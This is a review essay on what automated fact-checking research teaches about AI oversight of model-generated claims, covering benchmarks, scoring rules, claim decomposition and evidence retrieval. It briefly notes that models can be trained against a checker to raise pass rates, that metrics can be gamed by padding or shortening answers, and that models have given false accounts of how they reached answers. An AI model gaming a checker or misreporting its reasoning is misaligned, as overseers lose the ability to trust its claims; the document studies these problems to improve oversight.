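# Lessons from automated fact-checking for AI oversight of model-generated claims

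## Automated fact-checking and the oversight of AI claims

Automated fact-checking systems take a claim, look for evidence about it and return a verdict. The field grew out of journalism, where organisations such as PolitiFact check what politicians say, and most of its early systems checked claims made by people. The same methods are now also used to check the factual statements of language models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for document summaries, on which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported claims at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, even though each model was given the source text. The paper also cites a public database of 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content.

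AI safety researchers who work on scalable oversight study a wider version of this problem, which is how a weaker or slower overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. Checking a model's factual claims is a small part of that. Fact-checking researchers have spent more than a decade building automated fact-checkers and learning how they fail, so their results are an obvious place to look for lessons.

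In this section, the claimant is the person or model that made the claim. The checker is the whole system that gathers evidence and returns a verdict. The judge is the part of the checker, usually a language model, that reads the claim and the evidence and chooses the verdict.

### From claim to verdict

In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden had brought back none. To check this, a journalist has to find job figures for both administrations, decide which sources to trust and choose a fair starting date for the comparison. PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. It rated the claim false. Checking a claim like this can take a professional several hours or days.

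*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Claim detection means selecting the statements to check. Some researchers select claims whose truth the public would want to know, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases but not "water is wet". Others require only that evidence be available, which rules out a stranger's claim to have woken at seven this morning.

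Evidence retrieval is the search for text, tables or other material that bears on the claim. Some early systems skipped it and judged claims by their wording alone, which fails on well-written falsehoods such as those language models can produce. Most systems that do search assume their source is trustworthy, whether it is Wikipedia or the results of a search engine, and so treat agreement with that source as truth. Guo and colleagues prefer to label verdicts "supported" and "refuted" rather than "true" and "false", because in many cases the system has not assessed the evidence itself.

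Claim verification includes a verdict and its justification. Besides "supported" and "refuted", many checkers can return "not enough information" (NEI), meaning that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. The justification should explain how the evidence leads to the verdict, not just list links. It should also reflect the reasoning the system actually used, which even a readable and convincing explanation may not do.

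### FEVER, and a score that demands evidence

Researchers need claims with known answers to train and test automated fact-checkers. *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides 185,445 of them. Annotators received random sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and used them to write short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making them more general, and making them more specific. Most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not". The researchers redesigned the interface to discourage this, but some labels can still be guessed from the wording of the claims.

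In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or NEI without knowing which sentence it came from. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. The researchers asked them to be cautious. For example, the right label for "Shakira is Canadian" was NEI, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two nationalities. To label the claim refuted, an annotator needed more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

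FEVER's most useful contribution to oversight is probably its scoring rule. A checker can reach the right verdict by guessing, or from a sentence that only half bears on the claim, and plain accuracy treats that as success. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report a stricter number, the FEVER score. A verdict of supported or refuted earns credit only if it is correct and the checker has also returned at least one complete set of evidence. For n claims:

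FEVER score = (1/n) Σᵢ [ŷᵢ = yᵢ] × [yᵢ = NEI, or Eᵢⱼ ⊆ Êᵢ for some j]

Here yᵢ is the annotators' label for claim i, ŷᵢ is the checker's verdict, and Êᵢ is the set of sentences the checker returned. Each Eᵢⱼ is a minimal set of sentences sufficient to settle the claim. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

About 17% of FEVER's claims require combining evidence from multiple sentences. One example is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another lists that county as the most populous. A checker that labels the claim "supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots scores zero on that claim.

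The rule makes a large difference. The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built got 50.91% of verdicts right, but only 31.87% once correct evidence was also necessary, so more than a third of its correct verdicts lacked proper evidence. The rule also has a hole in it. NEI needs no evidence, and the test set holds equal numbers of each label, so a program that answered NEI to everything would score 33.33% and beat the baseline. (The best of the 23 teams in the 2018 competition reached 64.21%.)

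The annotators' own evidence was also incomplete. After the competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims along with evidence that the competing systems had found, and 87 claims labelled NEI (not enough information) turned out to be supported or refuted. Some of the systems' apparent errors were therefore cases where a system had found evidence that the annotators had missed. The rate across the whole dataset is probably lower, because the volunteers only rechecked claims that at least one system had apparently got wrong.

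### Claims from science and from the news

Research findings are harder to check than Wikipedia facts. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims, mostly biomedical, with 5,183 abstracts to check them against. They began with sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators with relevant training rewrote each sentence as a claim about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Cited papers usually support the sentences that cite them, so few of these claims were refuted, and an expert wrote negated claims to add more. Other annotators then compared each claim with the cited abstracts, labeled it, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

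Wadden and colleagues label pairs of claims and abstracts. They do not judge whether a claim is true overall, because that would take a systematic review by a team of experts. This matters for oversight because abstracts can disagree. Their system found abstracts both supporting and refuting the claim that the coronavirus cannot thrive in warmer climates. A checker that stops after retrieving one of these abstracts will return a confident verdict based on genuine evidence, even though other abstracts contradict it. Searching more widely helps but makes retrieval harder. A successor, SciFact-Open, expands the collection to 500,000 abstracts, according to *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a related benchmark for materials science.

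*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims that had actually circulated. (It classes SciFact's claims as synthetic, though Wadden and colleagues call them natural.) The researchers started from 8,000 fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked. One annotator extracted the claim and added any missing context, since "we have 21 million unemployed" cannot be checked until the reader knows who "we" are. A second annotator turned the journalist's inquiry into questions, answered them from web pages and gave a provisional verdict. The search tool showed only pages that it dated before the claim, to exclude leaked evidence, which exists only because someone has already checked the claim. A third annotator saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a verdict with a written justification. If the two verdicts differed, new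 annotators repeated the work, and if they differed again, the researchers discarded the claim.

AVeriTeC also has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Only 6 to 8% of the claims receive it. Between 57 and 62% are refuted, because journalists tend to pick claims that look false. The dataset is therefore a poor match for a language model's answers, in which most statements are presumably fine and the checker has to find the few that are not.

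The scoring follows FEVER's principle but doesn't require an exact match, since two checkers may find the same fact on different websites. A program pairs the checker's questions and answers with the annotators' to maximize the overall similarity of wording. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the verdict gets no credit.

### How this bears on scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" has shifted a little in meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the supervision of "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Checking a model's factual output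 raises both problems, since there is too much of it to read and the reader may know less than the model.

Bowman and colleagues say supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques. A checker can provide all three. Its verdict is a label, its justification can serve as a critique, and a developer can turn the verdict into a reward in training. They also expect success to involve "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models", which nearly describes fact-checking a model's claims.

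Sandwiching, a method for studying AI oversight, shows how oversight differs from fact-checking. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts only grade the result at the end. In one example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model. They may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature, where a fact-checker would look first. Fact-checking methods therefore cover the part of oversight where somebody has already written down the relevant evidence. If a model's claim goes beyond the written record, an honest checker can only answer "not enough information" (NEI).

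In a small experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant to answer hard exam questions and questions about long stories they had no time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results are encouraging, but the experiment had only four participants per task and used a 2022 model that was not deliberately misleading.

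| | Checking people's claims | Checking a language model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find evidence, reach a verdict, justify it | The same |
| Volume | Small enough for journalists to choose what to check | Far beyond what people can read |
| Claimant's ability | Experts can usually be found who know as much | The claimant may know more than the checker |
| Training against the checker | Claimants adapt slowly, by trial and error | Developers can train the claimant on the checker's verdicts |
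| Sources and logs | Often private, or missing | Overseers can ask for sources and keep records of searches and reasoning |

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that more than 400 fact-checking organisations together produce about 110,000 checks a year. Hobbs and Hinson ran 29,320 claims through their checker in one test, more than a quarter of that total. Automated checkers can plainly handle this volume, but it is less clear whether people can keep up with their output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

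Oversight researchers typically worry about claims from a system more capable than its overseer, a case that fact-checking datasets barely cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint agenda from more than 100 contributors, notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing systems. There is some evidence that model-written falsehoods are harder to spot. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), language models rated the credibility of genuine and false items. For two of the models, the gap between the ratings was 1.80 and 1.48 points wider on archived claims from fact-checkers than on model-generated text. This evidence is weak because the two collections also differ in format and source, and the models in the archive test were small or old by 2026 standards.

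Developers can train a model against the system that checks its claims, adjusting it thousands of times to raise its pass rate. Journalism has no real counterpart to this, although a politician may learn which claims get caught. The Singapore Consensus warns that using a monitor's outputs as a training signal risks making the monitor less reliable.

An overseer's one advantage over a fact-checker is access to sources and logs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. A search finds useful evidence only if the checker knows the reasoning behind the claim, which is that manufacturers need a chemical from sharks. A checker may be unable to recover that reasoning from a human claimant, but an overseer can ask a model for it or read the log. The model's answer can suggest what to investigate, but it doesn't prove how the model reached the claim, since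 models have presented a logical argument as the basis for answers they actually took from a hint.

### An early look from the alignment side

Around 2021, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, spent a few days reading the fact-checking literature for lessons and found no major surprises or insights. The contributor blamed much of this on the data. Good explanations took people too long to write in the numbers needed for training, and the claims in the FEVER dataset were simple and often of low quality ("Adrienne Bailon is an accountant"). The models were also weak. The most advanced one the contributor found had 110 million parameters and correctly judged about 70% of simple statements about Wikipedia tables. The contributor guessed that a somewhat useful system was two to five years away.

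That guess has held up fairly well. The systems of the time chained separate models for finding documents, picking sentences and reaching a verdict. *ClaimCheck* (2025) uses a single language model with four billion parameters to plan, write web searches, summarize evidence and reach a verdict. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey that now covers 199 papers, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues find such models in use at every stage. The models are also used to grade other systems and to generate training examples, which makes the shortage of training data much less of an obstacle. Hobbs and Hinson credit an earlier checker, MiniCheck, with showing that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at comparing claims with documents.

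Language models introduced new faults into automated fact-checking. Vykopal and colleagues list hallucination and limited faithfulness to the evidence, so the checker, like the claimant, can now make things up. They also report that researchers still generally conceive of these systems as aids to human decisions. Accuracy also needs to improve. The best checkers score about 79.5% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that supplies the source document and so doesn't test the search for evidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, and random guessing would score 50%.

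The Alignment Forum post includes the complaint that nobody was working on a system that tries hard to find the truth, as opposed to one that reproduces what a human checker would say. This complaint has held up better than the post's others. LLM-AggreFact still uses human labels as its answers, so a checker that noticed something the annotators had missed would lose points for it, as the FEVER systems did until volunteers went back and checked.

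## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

FEVER's annotators wrote claims that each stated a single fact, which language models rarely do. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in short biographies by ChatGPT. About 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A single verdict on such a sentence would be wrong about part of it, so most checkers of long answers split the answer into small sub-claims and check each one, a method called decompose-then-verify.

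Splitting an answer into claims is clearly useful for measuring how much of the answer is right. It is much less clear that splitting makes a checker's verdicts more accurate, and in several experiments it made them less accurate.

### One sentence, step by step

Take an invented answer about a new drug: "The 2023 trial enrolled 1,200 patients, and the drug cut admissions by 40%, which led regulators to approve it." The checker first selects the parts that evidence could settle. All of this sentence qualifies, whereas a remark that the results were exciting would not. The checker then splits the sentence:

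- The trial took place in 2023.
- The trial enrolled 1,200 patients.
- The drug cut admissions by 40%.
- Regulators approved the drug.

The checker can't search for evidence on these sub-claims yet because they don't name the trial or the drug. Each one has to be rewritten with the missing names from the surrounding text, a step called decontextualization. In a simple example from *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein at the word "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which can't be checked until his name replaces "He".

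Some gaps are harder to fill. A 40% cut needs a comparison, perhaps with a placebo or the year before, and the sentence gives none. If the splitter guesses, the checker tests a claim the model never made. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) instruct their splitter to give up on a sentence when the context doesn't fill the gap. They also rewrite sentences before splitting them. Claimify, a 2025 system by Metropolitansky and Larson, has separate stages for selecting sentences, resolving ambiguity and extracting claims. Magomere and colleagues object that such pipelines add cost and delay.

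The four sub-claims also omit the original sentence's claim that the fall in admissions led to the approval. Preserving this link requires a fifth sub-claim, "Regulators approved the drug because it cut admissions", which splitters tend not to produce.

Once the checker has found evidence and reached a verdict on each sub-claim, it has to combine the verdicts. A common rule accepts the sentence only if every part passes. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, write it as a logical "and":

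verdict = V(c₁) ∧ V(c₂) ∧ … ∧ V(cₘ)

Here V(c) is true if the judge finds sub-claim c supported.

Errors add up quickly under this rule. Suppose each of the four checks is independently right 95% of the time. A set of four true sub-claims then passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the checker rejects nearly one correct sentence in five. If exactly one sub-claim is false, the set passes only if the three other checks are right and the check on the false one is wrong, which has probability 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4%.

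This is worthwhile when false sentences are common or do serious harm, but not when most sentences are true. If nine sentences in ten were wholly true and the tenth contained one false sub-claim, about 64% of the checker's rejections would be false alarms. Longer answers are more likely to be wrongly rejected. Magomere and colleagues tested their splitter on Microsoft Copilot answers that split into about 30 sub-claims each. At 95% accuracy per check, a wholly true answer of that length would pass only 21% of the time, and raising that to 81% would require a judge that is right 99.3% of the time. Real checks share a judge and often share sources, so their errors cluster, and true answers should pass somewhat more often than these figures suggest. For whole answers, Magomere and colleagues use a softer rule, which takes the harmonic mean of the judge's scores and accepts the answer if the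 mean exceeds 0.5.

### Scoring an answer by its parts

Min and colleagues wanted a score for a whole model, not a yes or no for each answer. Their measure, FActScore, is factual precision: the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. For an answer y that splits into a set A of claims, and a source C:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ [C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

The bracket is 1 or 0, as in the FEVER score. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. If Wikipedia supported three of the four sub-claims about the drug trial, the sentence would score 75%.

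Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected an older model's rough split of each biography into individual facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5% of those in biographies by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those systems are long out of date, but their pattern of errors may still help an overseer decide where to look. ChatGPT's average fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and for all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less reliable than those near the start.

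The researchers also automated the procedure and reported an error rate below 2%. That figure measures how closely the automated checker estimated a model's overall score. A checker can estimate an average well while misjudging many individual facts, as long as wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancel. Such a checker is adequate for ranking models but not for telling a user which sentence to distrust.

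FActScore rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly satisfy all three. The last assumption often fails for scientific claims, as SciFact's conflicting abstracts on the coronavirus and climate showed.

The assumption about disputes is shaky even for biographies. Min and colleagues had two annotators label a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of facts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports lower agreement in a smaller test, in which two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data and agreed on only 73%. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77%. The paper treats this as evidence that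 the model can replace a human annotator. The model does no worse than a human by this measure, but the students disagreed too often for the test to show that either they or the model were right.

Equal weighting is the easiest assumption to drop. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, check answers to veterinary questions, where a wrong dose matters far more than the wrong year for a study. A language model rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score is then:

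score = 1 − Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢᵖ

Here wᵢ is the harm rating, vᵢ is 1 if the cited excerpt supports the claim and 0 if not, and p is 2.426. This value of p gives the most harmful level half the total weight when all five levels are equally common. If the trial's date is rated 1, its size 2, the approval 4 and the 40% cut 5, the sentence scores 99% when only the date lacks support and 42% when only the 40% cut does. FActScore would give 75% in both cases.

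FActScore also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks each fact with Google searches, and the measure that goes with it, F1@K, penalizes short answers. If S of an answer's |A| claims have support, and a full answer should contain K supported claims:

P = S/|A|

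R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is factual precision, and R approximates recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer covers. With K = 40, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.40. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores 0.89.

Someone has to choose K, and no value is obviously right. VeriScore, a successor metric (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), sets K to the median number of supported claims that models produced in the same domain, so the standard for completeness is what other models wrote. R also counts supported claims whether or not they help answer the question, so a model can raise its score by padding its answer with true but irrelevant claims until it reaches K.

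FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, but advice, opinions and stories contain many sentences that no evidence could settle. VeriScore's main correction is to extract only claims about an event or a state, with the details of time and place needed to look them up. Human raters found its claims more sensible than those of earlier methods across eight kinds of writing. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of task, such as biographies, did not necessarily predict its score on another. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that is reliable on easy topics will be reliable on others.

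Researchers still use these measures, mostly with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports F1@K for models that it trains to be more factual. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore that keeps all three original assumptions. None of this work has solved the problem of extracting claims. Kartáč and colleagues cite a finding that, on medical text, FActScore produces many redundant, incomplete or made-up claims, while VeriScore leaves many out.

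### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Scores like these by definition require splitting the answer into claims, but a checker that only has to accept or reject a sentence could judge it whole. *MiniCheck* (2024) compares the two approaches on LLM-AggreFact, which supplies the source document. Splitting each claim into its two to four facts, and requiring all of them to pass, raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and cost two to four times as much. Among seven smaller checkers, four improved and three got worse, with changes between −3.3 and +1.2 points.

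Rewriting claims to stand alone did no better. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight checkers improved. Apparently a checker that has the right document can usually work out who "he" is. The paper says that both splitting and rewriting may still be necessary when searching for that document. A search for the whole sentence about the drug trial could easily return news of the approval and nothing on how many patients took part.

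Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on when splitting helps, reported in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then judged the rumours true or false with different kinds of help. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the two verdicts.

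| What the judge received with the rumour | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no split | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
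| Sub-claims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasize that splitting raised the judge's score by 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but the judge in that condition also received the correct answer to every sub-claim. Without those answers, the judge did slightly worse with the same matched evidence than with no split. When the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, even with the correct answers. On two other datasets, where the judge had repeated evidence and no correct answers, splitting made no clear difference on one (−0.01) and clearly lowered the score on the other (−0.07).

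The rows with predicted labels are closer to real use, where nobody supplies the correct labels. They appear to come from a smaller test set, so they aren't exactly comparable with the other rows. With matched evidence, the judge tolerated a fair number of wrong labels. With repeated evidence, its score collapsed. Akhter and colleagues also tried labels from a much weaker model that often abstained, and with matched evidence the final score was nearly as good (0.584). They conclude that abstaining on a sub-claim does less harm than guessing. This seems plausible, but the weaker model's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12) that the experiment barely supports it. The weaker model also recognized only about 4% of the false sub-claims.

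Tran and colleagues report much larger gains. They compared no splitting, FActScore's way of splitting and their own method on five datasets, using the same judge throughout. FActScore's method lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 80.9% on FEVER, whose claims were already short, and from 69.1% to 49.4% on a set of claims about COVID-19. On SciFact it raised accuracy from 54.1% to 75.4%. Their own method raised accuracy on all five datasets, by between 0.2 points on FEVER and 25.8 points on SciFact.

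Two claims about a gene variant, APOE4, illustrate the SciFact result. In both, the variant increases two harmful processes in nerve cells, but one claim has it "delaying" the cells' degeneration and the other has it "causing" the degeneration. Only the first is right. When the model judged each claim whole, it accepted both, presumably because the evidence for the shared parts outweighed the one word that differed. When the claims were split, the model rejected the false part.

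There are two reasons to discount the 25.8-point gain. First, Tran and colleagues describe their rule for combining verdicts in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that refutes the whole claim if any part fails. The false APOE4 example works only under the stricter rule, since a majority vote would have accepted the claim by two parts to one. Second, by their count, SciFact's test set has 124 refuted claims and 64 supported ones, so refuting every claim would score 66%, well above the unsplit judge's 54.1%. A rule that makes refutation more likely would raise accuracy on such a set even if splitting did nothing. Splitting probably did help, since the final accuracy was 79.9%, but it is hard to say how much.

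Splitting can also distract a judge that reasons at length. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) used an eight-billion-parameter model to check claims involving numbers, producing ten lines of reasoning per claim. Breaking the claims into sub-questions made almost no difference when the verdict came from a majority vote (46.2 against 46.4 macro-F1, on a scale of 100). When a trained model picked the best line of reasoning, sub-questions lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.8. They found that some sub-questions concerned side issues and distracted the model. They also suggest that ten attempts at a claim already cover its different aspects, so splitting adds little.

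Earlier studies had disagreed in much the same way. According to Akhter and colleagues, Wanner and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of splitting depends on the method used. *Decomposition Dilemmas*, by Hu and colleagues, traced the disagreement to several factors, including how researchers define a split and how they attach evidence to each piece. Lu and colleagues report that Hu's team also found that weak judges benefit more than strong ones because the pieces are simpler. If so, the strongest models of late 2026 may gain very little accuracy from splitting when they already have the evidence, though this is a guess, since none of these experiments tested such a model.

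### Training the splitter

If the best split depends on the judge, a developer can try to learn the best split for a given judge. Lu and colleagues measured a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a single fact has size 0 and four facts have size 2. They then compared judges' confidence on claims of each size. One judge based on Llama 3 was most confident on single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking did best with four facts at a time. FActScore's instructions always aim for single facts, so they suit the Llama 3 judge but not the smaller model.

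Lu and colleagues trained a small controller that decides, claim by claim, whether to split further. They couldn't reward it for correct verdicts, since nobody had labelled the newly created sub-claims. They rewarded it for making the judge more confident, with confidence defined as:

confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

In Lu and colleagues' data, confidence and accuracy rose together across judges and claim sizes, with a correlation of 0.88. Training weakened this connection. On multi-fact claims from PerplexityAI, confidence rose and accuracy improved by 0.12 on average. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence also rose, but accuracy barely changed overall and fell sharply in some cases. For four-fact ChatGPT claims with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.84 using FActScore's splitting. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the judge being too weak for the harder ChatGPT claims.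 This failure is worrying for an overseer because the checker's confidence rises without its accuracy improving, so its confidence scores won't reveal the problem.

Magomere and colleagues avoided this by rewarding several things at once. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter splitter on examples from a model 50 times larger, then rewarded it for correct final verdicts on sentences with known labels, for proper formatting, and for sub-claims that passed a quality checklist. Averaged over six tests, the checker reached 71.8 macro-F1 with this splitter, compared with 69.8 with VeriScore's instructions and 65.5 with FActScore's. (Some of the baseline figures come from Hu and colleagues' similar but separate experiments.) FActScore's instructions also produced almost three times as many sub-claims, 22.9 per input against 8.1, including trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Each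 sub-claim needs a search and a verdict, and trivially true ones inflate factual precision.

The training seems to have made a small model only as good as a large one. Models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, given the same instructions but without this training, scored 71.3 and 71.1. When the researchers rewarded only the format and the verdicts, the splitter learned to split answers less. This improved its results on biographies like those it had trained on, but lowered its score on a set of general-knowledge answers from 68.6 before training to 64.9 or lower.

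Coarse splits can also score well on average while missing most errors. In Magomere's tests on the long Copilot answers, Lu's method had a higher macro-F1 than Magomere's. But it recognized 94% of the supported answers and only 8% of the unsupported ones, which makes it nearly useless for finding mistakes. With Magomere's splitter, the checker recognized 61% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported ones. Neither result is good, but an overseer would surely prefer Magomere's.

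### When every part is true and the whole misleads

Suppose that the 2023 trial enrolled 1,200 patients, the drug cut admissions by 40%, and regulators approved it, but based on a different trial. The splitter dropped the sentence's only false claim, that this trial led to the approval, so all four sub-claims pass and the sentence scores 100% on FActScore.

This loss comes partly from how researchers judge splitters. Tran and colleagues split the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into a statement about the crash and a statement about the website. This split scores perfectly on their measures, since each piece states one thing and the time appears in at least one of them. They worry that the second piece has lost its time, but losing the causal link doesn't lower either score. Their atomicity check counts subordinate clauses of this kind as faults,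 so a splitter that kept "because" would score lower. About 72% of the sentences in one of their test sets contain "because", and the reference answers split sentences at their conjunctions.

Losing even a few words when splitting a sentence can change its meaning. Tran and colleagues compared FActScore's splits with the original sentences and found one that omitted the number from "1,000 years". Another turned what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. A checker might then refute a claim that the model never made, or support a stronger claim than the evidence warrants.

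A writer can also mislead by leaving things out. If the drug cut admissions but more patients died, an answer that mentions only admissions contains nothing false to extract. F1@K doesn't catch the omission, because it counts the supported claims in an answer, not which ones are missing. The order of sentences can also mislead. "The company published its results. Regulators opened an inquiry" suggests a connection that neither sentence states, and no splitter will list it. A judge can apply AVeriTeC's cherry-picking verdict only if it sees the whole claim.

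One plausible repair, used by Magomere and colleagues, is to tell the splitter to list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and who said what, before splitting it, and to preserve them in the sub-claims. This should catch the false reason for the approval, but it won't catch an omission. To catch that, the judge would have to reread the full answer after checking the parts and ask what a reader would wrongly conclude from it. Akhter and colleagues give their judge the original rumour alongside the sub-claims, but they didn't test this on misleading combinations of true statements.

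### Oversight schemes that rely on splitting

Some proposals for scalable oversight assume that an overseer can answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. In iterated amplification, for example, a person splits a question into parts, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the answers. This system of person and model copies then helps train a stronger model. If this works, people could supervise answers they could not check as a whole.

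Fact-checking should be a favourable case for this idea. A sentence that joins facts with "and" is true exactly when all the facts are true, so it is obvious how to split the sentence and how to combine the results. Few hard questions are this simple. An overseer who asks whether a research plan is safe has to decide what the parts are, and two steps that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Dropping "because" when splitting a sentence is a smaller case of the same problem, since it loses the connection between the facts.

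The rumour experiment also suggests that combining sub-answers can limit performance. Even with a correct label and well-chosen evidence for every sub-claim, Qwen3-14B scored only 0.627. Some of the shortfall may come from the data, because the evidence covered only the two days around each event and the labels for the full rumours came from an earlier project. But if an oversight scheme depends on good sub-answers leading to a good final answer, its designers should test that step separately, by giving the overseer correct sub-answers and checking its final answer.

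These experiments are a limited test of the oversight proposals. Most of them split a claim once, with a fixed method, and used models far weaker than today's. A person or model working through a hard question can look at one answer before choosing the next subquestion, and go back when two answers conflict. That might prevent some of the losses described here, but it also adds steps over which errors can build up.

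For now, the best argument for splitting is that a verdict on each fact shows where an answer went wrong, which a single verdict on a whole sentence can't do. *MiniCheck* makes this argument even though splitting barely changed its accuracy. A reviewer with ten minutes would much rather know that the enrolment figure lacks support than that something on the page does. Akhter and colleagues list as an open question whether verdicts on each fact help human fact-checkers or just give them more to read.

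## Finding the evidence, and telling search errors from judging errors

Once a checker has claims it can look up, it has to find evidence about them. If a verdict is wrong, either the search missed the evidence or the judge misread it, and an accuracy score doesn't show which. Developers need to know which step failed because improving one won't fix errors in the other.

### How a checker searches

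Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. BM25, the usual formula, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the length of the passage. It can miss a passage that states the same fact in different words. Embedding search deals with this by using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the claim's. A hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two rankings, often with this formula:

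score(d) = Σ 1/(60 + r)

Here r is the position of passage d in a ranking, counting from 0, and the sum runs over the rankings that include d. A passage in tenth place in both rankings scores 0.029, while a passage that is first in one and missing from the other scores 0.017. A reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and a passage together, can then reorder the best candidates before the top few go to the judge.

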